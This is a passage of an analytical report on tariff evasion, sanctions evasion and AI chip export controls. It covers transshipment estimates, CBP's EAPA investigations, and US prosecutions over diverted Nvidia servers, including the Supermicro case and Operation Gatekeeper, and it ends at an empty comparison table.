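- In the rest of the world, China's market share grows faster than the third country's.
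- The third country's imports of the product from China are worth at least 75% of what it sells to the United States.

The condition about the rest of the world is meant to rule out real relocation of production. If Vietnam had become a better place to make solar panels, other countries should also have bought more of them. Between 2016 and 2020, US imports of Vietnamese solar panels rose from $535 million to $2.5 billion, and Vietnam's imports from China rose from $93 million to $3.4 billion. China's share of world solar panel imports grew from 31% to 41%, while Vietnam's stayed between 1% and 2%.

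This is good evidence that Vietnam had no general advantage in solar panels, but weaker evidence that the panels were Chinese. A company that moves production to Vietnam because of an American tariff may well sell almost everything to Americans, at least at first.

Freund estimates that transshipment peaked in 2020 at 7.5% of Vietnam's exports to the United States, or 10.8% under a looser definition, and never exceeded 1.5% of Mexico's. The Vietnamese peak is close to the provincial estimate of Iyoha and colleagues, which lends both some support because their methods are so different. Both estimates are far lower than one might infer from the growth in Vietnam's trade.

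### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States introduced a much wider range of tariffs by country, which gave exporters more reasons to claim a false origin. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) compares estimates by the bank Goldman Sachs, the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the supply-chain data companies Exiger and Altana, and the Commerce Department:

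| Source | Goods per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | About $40 billion | Rerouting alone |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $34 billion to $90 billion | Potential illegal transshipment |
| Commerce Department | $67 billion | Illegal transshipment through leading hubs in 2025 |
| Exiger | $75 billion | Central estimate from product and shipment data |
| Commerce Department | $109 billion | A broader measure of trade moving between countries |
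| Altana | $303 billion | Upper limit on trade that might be affected |

The White House warns that the estimates use different definitions and are not directly comparable. It also acknowledges that some of the shift away from China reflects lawful changes in production and investment. These concessions are worth taking seriously because the White House is arguing for stricter enforcement in the same document.

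The Commerce Department's $67 billion estimate comes from a method very close to the provincial measure for Vietnam. According to IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*, officials looked for goods with the same eight-digit product code that entered a region of Mexico, India or Vietnam from China and left it for the United States in the same quarter. Iyoha and colleagues put Vietnam's rerouted exports at $7.5 billion in 2021. Both figures can be right, because the newer one covers three countries and a period of higher tariffs. But like the provincial measure, the newer estimate can count goods as rerouted when they were really processed in the third country and kept the same product code.

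The estimates of lost revenue are even less certain. Commerce's figure of $28 billion is about 42% of the value of the goods it counts as transshipped. Fortune's *Trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) gives a loss of $19 billion to $34 billion on Exiger's $75 billion, or 25% to 45%. Multiplying the value of the goods by a tariff rate overstates the loss, because Americans would have bought fewer of them at the higher price.

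Other estimates are lower. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Washington's $70 Billion in Lost Protection* (2026) estimates about $14 billion of transshipment after April 2025, $9 billion of it through Southeast Asia. Computers, telecoms equipment and electrical machinery made up 41%. The $14 billion total is about a third of the lowest figure in the White House's range, even though the Coalition campaigns for tariffs and describes its estimates as upper bounds.

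Donato and Kitsios (2026), in *ASEAN's Trade and Investment in a Fragmented World*, found that several Southeast Asian countries' exports grew disproportionately in products that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs had targeted. Either rerouted goods or relocated production could explain this. The Maritime Executive's *Vietnam is Winning the Trade Wars* reports that Vietnam's exports to the United States and to the rest of the world each grew by about $34 billion in the latest year it covers, and evasion of American tariffs cannot explain the growth in exports to other countries.

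### Sanctions on Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned exports of many goods to Russia, including advanced semiconductors. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) studied EU and UK exports from 2017 to 2023. They focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between these countries and Russia with few checks.

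Their main comparison tests whether exports of sanctioned goods grew more than exports of other goods after the sanctions began, and whether that gap was larger for the three neighbours than for the rest of the world. Comparing sanctioned goods with ordinary goods accounts for the possibility that Armenians, for example, simply became richer and bought more of everything. Comparing the neighbours with other countries accounts for a worldwide boom in sanctioned products. The economists found that exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by roughly an extra 25% to 45%, and that new supply routes took two to four months to emerge.

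Many of these goods never arrived. Lorries from Europe to Armenia or Central Asia can travel through Russia, and a shipment can stay there. To find such cases, Chupilkin and colleagues took the log of reported imports divided by reported exports, which is the evasion gap with its sign reversed. This measure was close to zero for the three countries from 2017 to 2021, then fell by more than 40 percentage points in 2022. More than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of 2022 and 2023.

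Armenian and Kyrgyz customs had previously recorded between 89% and 110% of what the EU and UK reported sending under one code for vehicle parts, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. Across all goods, trade lost in transit made up about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries. The economists found no increase in missing trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union.

The extra exports to the three neighbours equalled less than 10% of the fall in direct EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. Exporters in China and Türkiye replaced more of the lost supply by selling to Russia directly. But for more than 450 product codes, the extra exports to the neighbours equalled more than 50% of the fall in direct exports, and for portable computers the figure was well over 100%.

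Misclassification seems to have mattered much less than it did in China's tariff evasion. Exporters shipped more goods under codes similar to those of sanctioned products, but the economists saw no sign that false product codes played a large part overall. That makes sense if the sanctions applied only to Russia, because an exporter who lists Armenia as the destination can describe the product accurately.

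In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Missing trade in these goods then declined relative to goods outside the sanctions, though it did not stop. Rerouting was also weaker for products whose buyers often use letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. These usually involve a bank on each side, and both banks have to check the customer.

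Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* reaches a similar conclusion from International Monetary Fund data. Exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus grew more than local demand can explain, although the researchers call their evidence circumstantial. More recent evidence on military goods is thinner. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* cites a think tank's finding that shipments of "some" high-priority items from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. These items include electronic components and machine tools.

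Broad product codes limit this research. The EU sanctioned champagne but not prosecco, although the two share a six-digit code. AI servers and office servers can share one too. A suspicious rise in trade under such a code does not show how much of the rise came from the restricted product.

### What changes when the sale is illegal

A tariff evader saves the duty. A smuggler earns the difference between the price in the banned market and the price elsewhere:

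gain under a tariff = duty avoided − cost of evasion

gain under a ban = (price in the banned market − price elsewhere) − cost of smuggling

Importers can pay a tariff and trade legally, which limits the gain from evading it. If a server cost $300,000 in Malaysia and China charged a 25% duty on it, nobody would spend more than $75,000 to avoid the duty. A ban leaves no legal way to import the server, so its price in China can rise as high as buyers are willing to pay. If it reached $450,000, a smuggler would have $150,000 to spend on shell companies, false papers and bribes, and could keep the rest.

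Enforcement may also raise the reward for smuggling chips, unlike the reward for evading tariffs, which is the duty saved and doesn't depend on how many other evaders are caught. Catching some chip smugglers makes chips scarcer in China, which may raise the price the others can charge. Enforcement can still reduce the number of chips that arrive.

If Chinese companies could buy as many licensed H200s as they wanted by paying the 25% American tariff, few would pay a smuggler much more than the tariff-inclusive price for the same chip. But the American cap on shipments, Beijing's import permissions and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping have all restricted the legal supply.

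After the sanctions on Russia, the average price per unit of EU exports to the three neighbours rose by only about 3%, while the price of those countries' exports to Russia rose by around 70%, and by more for dual-use goods. Part of this may reflect a change in the mix of products, but most of the premium seems to have arisen after the goods left the original European seller. An American or Taiwanese server maker might likewise see nothing odd in the price its customer pays.

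The ban also changes who has a reason to lie. In the Hong Kong studies, the Chinese importer wanted to hide goods from Chinese tax officials, while the exporter owed no Chinese tax on what it declared in Hong Kong, so economists could treat the export record as roughly true. With AI chips, an exporter in a third country has reason to hide the destination. The Chinese importer generally pays no duty on a server, and Chinese customs doesn't enforce American export law, so the import record may be more accurate. The evasion gap could then turn negative, with China recording more imports than the third country reports sending.

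Server trade between Malaysia and China is an obvious place to look for a gap between reported exports and imports, which would be a useful sign of diversion. But goods that neither side declares leave no gap, and Beijing's restrictions on imports of some Nvidia chips give importers their own reason to hide them. Import statistics also often list goods by origin rather than by the last country they left. China may record a Taiwanese server that came through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, so a gap with Malaysia could also be an accounting difference.

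The regression of the gap on the tax rate can't be applied to export controls on AI chips. Fisman and Wei compared more than a thousand products with many different rates, whereas advanced AI chips fall under a handful of codes and a ban has no rate. Treating the ban as a very high tariff and multiplying it by 2.93 would be a mistake, especially since the effect in their data levelled off at high rates.

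The three-way comparison from the Russian research is more promising, but it has a serious problem too. Demand for AI computing surged at about the same time as the controls were introduced. If companies build real data centres in Malaysia, its imports of controlled servers will rise after 2022, by more than its imports of other goods and perhaps by more than in most other countries. Diversion to China would produce the same pattern. Data centres therefore complicate this comparison as relocated factories do in Vietnam, and adding more countries or products won't necessarily solve the problem.

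More detailed records might help, as they did in Vietnam. An investigator could compare a region's server imports with the electricity and floor space of its data centres. They could also look for importers that are only a few months old, since new firms accounted for nearly all of the tariff-driven increase in firm-level rerouting through Vietnam. But new firms are common in any building boom, so a company's age may be a good reason to inspect it but is poor evidence of smuggling.

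## How customs agencies investigate false origin

Trade statistics can suggest that some of a country's exports really come from China, but they can't establish where one container of pencils came from. To charge an importer more duty, CBP needs evidence about particular shipments. The Enforce and Protect Act (EAPA) of 2016 gives it a formal procedure for getting that evidence.

The Act covers antidumping duties, which the United States charges on goods that foreign companies sell below fair value, and countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies. Each usually applies to one product from one country, at a rate that can exceed 100%, so an importer can save a lot by naming a different country. The Act does not cover the broader country tariffs imposed since 2018.

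### From allegation to determination

A case usually starts with an allegation from an American company that competes with the importer, though federal agencies can make one too. The accuser has to name the importer, describe the goods, identify the duty and supply whatever evidence it can reasonably get. CBP's *EAPA Overview* counts the later deadlines from the day the agency opens the case:

| Stage | Time limit | Standard of evidence |
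|---|---|---|
| Opening | 15 business days after CBP receives the allegation | Information "reasonably suggests" evasion |
| Interim measures | Day 90 | Reasonable suspicion |
| Close of the record | Day 200 | None |
| Determination | Day 300, unless CBP extends it | Substantial evidence |
| Review within CBP | 90 business days | A fresh look at the case |
| Request for court review | 30 business days | None |

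CBP takes interim measures to protect revenue while it investigates. It suspends liquidation, its final calculation of the duty on a shipment, so that it can still increase the amount owed. It can also demand cash deposits and, as the National Law Review notes, examine the importer's shipments intensively.

CBP then sends questionnaires to the importer and the foreign companies, asking for production records, import documents and financial information. It may also ask to visit the supposed factory. A foreign company can refuse, but CBP may then draw an "adverse inference", which means choosing the available facts that count against that company.

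An importer can lose because its supplier refuses an inspection, as happened to Superior, which imported quartz countertops from Vietnam. According to the US Court of International Trade in *Superior Commercial Solutions, LLC v. United States* (2025), the suppliers agreed to inspections and then withdrew their consent. Superior admitted that about a third of its shipments from one supplier contained Chinese slabs, and CBP treated everything from the suppliers as Chinese. The court accepted this because of the adverse inference, but said that evidence about a third of the shipments might not otherwise have been enough. Superior said it had not known about the Chinese slabs, but the Act does not require intent.

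The court also found that CBP had acted too slowly. CBP received the allegation on 8 September 2022 but did not open the case until 28 October, because its regulation counts the 15-day deadline from the date it acknowledges receipt. CBP's *Investigation of Claims of Evasion of Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2024) had defended this delay as a way to avoid wasting staff time on incomplete allegations. The court held that the deadline runs from the date the allegation arrives, so CBP should have opened the case by 29 September.

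CBP first told Superior about the investigation in January 2023, when it announced deposits of 371.47%. The court ruled that an importer must have a chance to respond before such measures take effect, and ordered CBP to lift them for goods that entered after 29 September. Earlier notice is fairer, but it also gives dishonest importers more time to destroy records.

### How CBP proved that Philippine pencils were Chinese

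The United States has charged antidumping duties on Chinese pencils since 1994. In February 2018, the pencil company Dixon Ticonderoga told CBP that its competitor Royal Brush was importing Chinese pencils through the Philippines. CBP opened a case a month later and sent an attaché to the supposed factory at Subic Bay.

The attaché found dust or cobwebs on the machines and saw no raw materials, according to the US Court of International Trade in *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2021). Workers were sharpening finished pencils or making other minor changes to them, and repacking Chinese pencils in boxes labelled "Made in Philippines".

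The factory might have been idle only because of a slow month, so CBP returned for four days in November. This time it announced the visit and asked the company to show how it had made the pencils on five specific invoices. The company could not provide inventory records for the pencils it had bought from Chinese suppliers, and it had deleted emails and altered or redacted other documents. Some of its officers also held positions at Chinese trading companies. Quality certificates that Royal Brush had submitted listed China as the pencils' origin.

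CBP then tested whether the factory could have made everything it exported. It used payroll records to check whether enough people had worked enough shifts. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

maximum output = workers × shifts per worker × pencils per worker per shift

minimum from elsewhere = exports − maximum output

Suppose a factory has 50 workers, who each work 250 shifts a year and make at most 2,000 pencils per shift. It can make at most 25 million pencils a year. If it exported 40 million that year and had no old stock to sell, at least 15 million came from somewhere else.

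The real figures are confidential, but CBP found that the company's exports to the United States exceeded its capacity. The payroll records were also so poorly supported that CBP could not verify that the employees had been paid or that anything had been produced.

Royal Brush replied that, by CBP's own figures, the factory could have made all the pencils Royal Brush had ordered. This objection is reasonable, because an importer that bought 10 million pencils in the example above might have received only genuine Philippine ones. The court rejected it because CBP had turned to total capacity only after failing to verify production for Royal Brush's orders. A capacity test can show that a factory sold goods it didn't make, but investigators need invoices and production records to work out who bought them.

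CBP announced its finding of evasion in May 2019, 405 days after opening the case. In *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that CBP had violated the importer's right to due process by withholding evidence. In the version of the evidence it gave Royal Brush, CBP had replaced the capacity figures with words such as "number". CBP has since adopted a procedure that lets the parties' representatives see confidential evidence under a protective order, according to International Trade Today's *CBP Adds APO Process for EAPA Investigations* (2024).

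The appeal also revealed that CBP had already liquidated all five shipments in the case, contrary to the Act, and had charged antidumping duty on only two. Royal Brush could still face penalties, but CBP had failed to use the Act's main advantage, the power to postpone the final calculation of duties.

Seeing the evidence does not always help an importer. CBP reopened a case against Skyview, a company accused of bringing Chinese cabinets through Malaysia, and showed it previously withheld photographs of the supposed factory. Skyview offered no new evidence. Its own pictures showed a company sign, a waiting room, a conference table and some machines, and its videos of workers lasted between four and fifteen seconds. The US Court of International Trade upheld the finding of evasion in *Skyview Cabinet USA, Inc. v. United States* (2024), noting that Skyview could have filmed a walk through the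 factory. CBP has also erred in the importer's favour. In another case about Malaysian cabinets, its review office found no evasion, then reversed itself after the court sent the decision back.

### Cases and duties

In July 2026 CBP announced that it had uncovered more than $1 billion in additional duties owed under the Act. According to HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion*, this is 300% above the programme's annual average, which implies an average of about $250 million. By then CBP had issued 14 determinations in 2026 and sent investigators to Mexico, Thailand, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

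The announcement did not give the period in which CBP found the $1 billion, though Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP reports more than $1 billion in duties owed under EAPA* infers that it was roughly the past year. According to an earlier announcement, CBP found more than $400 million in unpaid duties between 20 January and 8 August 2025. Transport & Logistics ME's *US Customs Unearth Over 400 Million Dollars of Unpaid Duties* (2025) reports 89 cases for the same period.

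These totals are duties owed, and CBP may collect much less. The White House's June 2026 order, *Strengthening Customs Enforcement*, acknowledges that the government has difficulty collecting from foreign importers whose assets and managers are abroad.

The totals also include schemes that do not depend on a false claim of origin. In the first case that the Commerce Department referred to CBP, 14 importers of Indian steel rod had claimed a zero duty rate that did not apply to them, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Secures Win Following First-Time Duty Evasion Filing with CBP* (2026).

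A Justice Department task force on trade fraud reports a total of more than $1 billion. Cooley's *DOJ Trade Fraud Task Force Recoveries Top $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the figure combines recoveries, penalties and forfeitures with "publicly charged losses", which include amounts that prosecutors have alleged but not yet proved.

None of these figures shows what share of evasion the government catches. Before the Act, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that CBP could not readily say how many evasion cases it had confirmed and did not consistently track what happened to outside allegations. *CBP Touts (Some) Dumping Evasion Wins* (Bianchi, 2025) points out that CBP now publishes statistics on EAPA cases. But a record total could reflect more evasion, better detection or a few very large cases.

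### The transshipment duty of 2025

An executive order of 31 July 2025 imposed a 40% duty on goods that CBP found had been transshipped to evade that year's new country tariffs. This duty replaced the country tariff, and the importer still owed any penalties and other duties on goods from the true country of origin. For example, Vietnam's rate was 20%, so the tariff on a $100,000 shipment declared as Vietnamese would rise from $20,000 to $40,000 if CBP decided the goods were really Chinese.

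The order did not define transshipment. Read narrowly, the term meant goods with a false origin, such as Chinese pencils in Philippine boxes, and the order's reference to evasion supports this reading. But exporters worried that CBP might also apply the duty to goods made in Vietnamese factories with a lot of Chinese parts, even though such goods can count as Vietnamese under the substantial transformation test. The difference mattered a great deal for Vietnam, because Chinese inputs accounted for more than twice as much of its export growth as rerouting did, on the provincial measure of Iyoha and colleagues.

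The 40% duty ended before this question was settled. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for both the duty and these country tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. Livingston International's *The end to IEEPA tariffs* (2026) records that collection of tariffs under the affected orders, "including all modifications and amendments", ended on 24 February.

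CBP is refunding the emergency tariffs. By 31 July it had accepted claims covering 25.1 million import entries and removed the duties from about 17.7 million of them, according to Thomson Reuters' *IEEPA duty refund processing update* (2026). An importer that paid the 40% duty should be able to claim it back, but the ruling did not affect EAPA or the ordinary penalties for false declarations.

Garekar (2026), in *Trump’s war on tariff evasion could turn into a battle over global manufacturing*, suggests that the White House's August report on transshipment could lead to a fight over rules of origin. Kurian (2026), in *US transhipment crackdown raises compliance burden for exporters*, writes that a declaration of origin is no longer enough and that exporters now need evidence that can withstand scrutiny.

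### Applying these methods to AI chips

In a false-origin investigation, customs agencies check whether a factory could have made the goods. The equivalent check for AI chips is whether the buyer could house and power them.

A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 of these servers, but its data centre can supply only 4 megawatts to its computers. It can run about 400 servers at full power, so investigators should ask where the other 600 are.

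There may be an innocent explanation, because companies often order servers before a building or its power connection is ready. The test also misses some diversion. A data centre with 10 megawatts could power all 1,000 servers, but its owner might still send half of them to China. Electricity bills would help, as payroll records did in the pencil case, although other machines could account for the power used.

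Export control investigators can also trace individual invoices, as CBP did. In the quartz case, CBP compared how much the supplier had bought from China and Vietnam with how much it had sold. An investigator could likewise compare the servers a company has received with those it has installed, resold or stored. This should be easier than it was for pencils, because servers have serial numbers. Shared directors and missing emails are useful clues in both customs and export control cases.

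The complaint system is harder to copy for chip export controls. Dixon Ticonderoga lost sales when Royal Brush avoided duties, so it had a reason to look for evidence and take it to CBP. Chip diversion has no such obvious victim, because the manufacturer and the server company have both made a sale and the buyer in China wants the goods. A rival reseller might complain, but the government probably has to rely more on employees, banks and its own investigators.

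CBP also has more leverage over an American importer than BIS has over a foreign buyer. If a Vietnamese factory refuses an inspection, CBP can charge the American importer higher duties. If a foreign buyer refuses an end-use check, BIS can mainly restrict that buyer's future purchases. That matters less to a shell company that already has its servers and does not plan to order more.

The biggest difference between collecting duties and enforcing chip export controls is timing. CBP can collect duty after the goods have been used, as long as it has not finalised the bill and the importer can pay. A fine for diverting a server does not remove the server from a Chinese data centre. The closest equivalent to interim measures is a temporary denial order, with which BIS can bar a company from trading in US-controlled goods for up to 180 days at a time. The order can stop further shipments but rarely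 recovers goods already shipped. A capacity test for chips is therefore most useful before delivery, while the seller can still cancel the sale or BIS can still refuse a licence.

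## How servers were diverted, according to US prosecutors

In the AI chip cases they have brought since 2025, US prosecutors mostly allege lies about who was buying the goods and where they would end up, whereas importers in the customs cases lied about where goods came from.

There are at least six such cases, and the evidence varies in strength. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account. An indictment means a grand jury, which usually hears only from the prosecution, found enough evidence to justify a trial. Neither is a finding of guilt. The strongest evidence comes from guilty pleas by two men, Alan Hao Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun, and by Hsu's company.

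### The usual sequence

Most of the alleged schemes follow a similar pattern. A company that can legally buy the servers orders them, sometimes on the instructions of the people who want them for China. Someone then states in writing that this company is the end user, the party that will run the machines. The seller ships the servers to a third country, usually in Southeast Asia. Workers there repack them, and they are then shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong.

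The end-user statement matters because it makes the sale appear to need no licence. At the time of the alleged shipments, a seller could generally send these servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so the buyer gave the statement to the seller, and BIS had no application to examine.

The first delivery is often genuine. A server shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur may well arrive there accurately described on its packing list. An officer who opened the crate would find nothing wrong, because the only false claim is that the server will stay in Malaysia.

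When chips leave the United States directly for Hong Kong or mainland China, the smuggler has more reason to lie about what is in the box, and any relabelling has to happen in the United States.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that the three men were associated with the company.

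The US Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, shipped to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then sent on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they left for China.

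The only diverted amount that the Justice Department specifies is at least $510 million worth of servers, between late April and mid-May 2025. It also alleges that "massive quantities" were diverted over the whole scheme, but gives no total. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news stories often treat this as the value of the smuggled goods. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. The amount that reached China could be anywhere between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

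Even by the lower figure, about a fifth of what Company-1 bought in two years went to China in roughly three weeks.

Prosecutors allege that the three men also deceived Supermicro's compliance team. They and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the allocations of servers. In August 2025, Supermicro audited the warehouses where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China, and that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers (non-working physical replicas) in their place.

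Some of the dummies allegedly reappeared when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. According to AsiaOne, the indictment dates the staging to December 2025 and accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

The alleged false records in this case named the wrong buyer and the wrong destination. An American customs officer would have had little chance of noticing, because the servers were correctly described and going to the manufacturer's own premises in Taiwan. Customs officers in Company-1's country had a better chance, since half a billion dollars' worth of servers left for China within weeks. They would still have had to connect the unmarked boxes with the servers Company-1 claimed to be keeping. BIS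 could make that connection, but its officer reached the warehouse months after the servers had gone.

Sun first pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*, but on 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges that the Justice Department announced in March did not include the obstruction count. His plea is part of a deal whose cooperation terms are not public. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

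The plea makes the existence of a conspiracy much harder to dispute, but it does not establish what Liaw did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the lawyer said the company's response could produce documents relevant to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

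In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), Supermicro's chief executive wrote that the company appeared to be a victim of schemes that deceived both federal authorities and its compliance team. The prosecutors' account supports his claim about the compliance team. But they also allege that a board member helped a customer get past the company's checks, which would have weakened them. In August Supermicro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

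### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in which it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The Wire China notes that many of the smuggled chips were H200s, which the government had said the same day it would let Nvidia sell to China.

Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who was receiving them. The false descriptions included "adapter modules", according to Dennis (2026) in *Prosecutors Map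 Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*.

The $160 million overstates what China received. Covering Katy, a Texas news site, reports from court documents that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina, but paid only $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, instead describes the $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses. Both accounts could be right if Hsu agreed to sell chips that he never delivered.

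The relabelling comes from separate allegations against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. A criminal complaint accuses Gong's associates of buying chips through "straw purchasers", who order goods on behalf of a hidden buyer. They allegedly claimed that the chips were for American customers or for countries where no licence was needed. People working for Gong at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts.

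Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. They allege he helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. When federal authorities detained some equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed with others a story to get it released. According to The Wire China, Gong and Yuan both pleaded not guilty.

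US Customs and Border Protection had a better chance of noticing this scheme than the Supermicro one, because the goods were leaving an American port under a false description. An officer who opened the right box could have compared its contents with the declaration, but would still have had to recognise an Nvidia processor without its usual label. The suppliers might also have noticed that a customer was buying far more than its business could use.

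### Orders through Thailand that failed

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. According to the complaints, they tried to buy servers twice and obtained none either time.

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, from a Californian hardware company. Of these servers, 600 contained controlled chips. English allegedly placed the order in the name of a Thai company and signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China. In January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as part payment.

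The seller became suspicious when English emailed to ask it to add Zheng and Kelly to a discussion about the coming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The purchase did not go through.

In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with the same seller. This time he signed a certificate naming a second Thai company as the end user of 500 servers, and that deal failed too.

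Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence "works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The company deserves some credit for stopping this sale, but that is weak evidence that its checks work in general, because a sale that gets past them may never come to light. The Supermicro case is evidence against Nvidia's claim, and Dent (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials have reportedly found gaps in the company's checks. It is also worrying that English could return to the same seller only months after it had questioned his first order.

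The alleged lies were about the buyer and the destination, and the servers never reached a border where customs could examine them. BIS might have noticed if either company had filed a report on the first order, but the Justice Department's account does not mention one.

Much of the public evidence comes from the defendants' own messages. Kelly drafted an invitation to possible partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng told him to remove the references because they would attract the US government's attention. Kelly answered that others had already heard similar information. Zheng replied, "We just talk about it", and added that nobody could use it as evidence against them.

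### Greg Lui and two earlier cases

A federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui, a Californian reseller, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him on 1 October. The indictment has three counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Lui has not been convicted. Some reports probably confused him with Sun, who pleaded guilty a week after Lui's arrest. For example, Hart's *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (2026) mentions an indictment in its headline but a Supermicro contractor's conviction in its summary.

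There is also no public evidence that Lui was part of the Supermicro conspiracy. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found many Supermicro-based servers on the website of Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, but noted that the Justice Department did not name the manufacturer of the allegedly smuggled servers.

Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought servers from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, gave them false documents about the end users, and sent the servers to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes a January 2024 order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Lui and a co-conspirator allegedly arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list correctly indicated that the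 servers contained chips that could not be sent to China without a licence.

Two months later, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If prosecutors are right, the official knew about this diversion two and a half years before Lui's arrest. The public account leaves out why the official received the email and whether anyone told the United States. Malaysia might have had no law of its own to enforce, since the goods were correctly described and the rule that was broken was American.

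An earlier case involved a much smaller operation in Florida. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people, including Hon Ning Ho of Tampa, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (US Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to SFist (2025), the route ran through Thailand and Malaysia. Dennis reports that the group allegedly exported 400 A100s and received $3.89 million from China through a company called Janford Realtor. Agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s.

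Another complaint accuses Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of sending chips to China through Malaysia (US Department of Justice, 2025). PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars'* reports that they allegedly received payments of $1 million from companies in China.

### The cases compared

Prosecutors rarely explain what first drew their attention to a scheme. The discovery column therefore lists the checks and evidence they have made public, which may not be what started the investigation. A dash marks missing details.

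| Case | Value | Route | False statement | Checks and evidence | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
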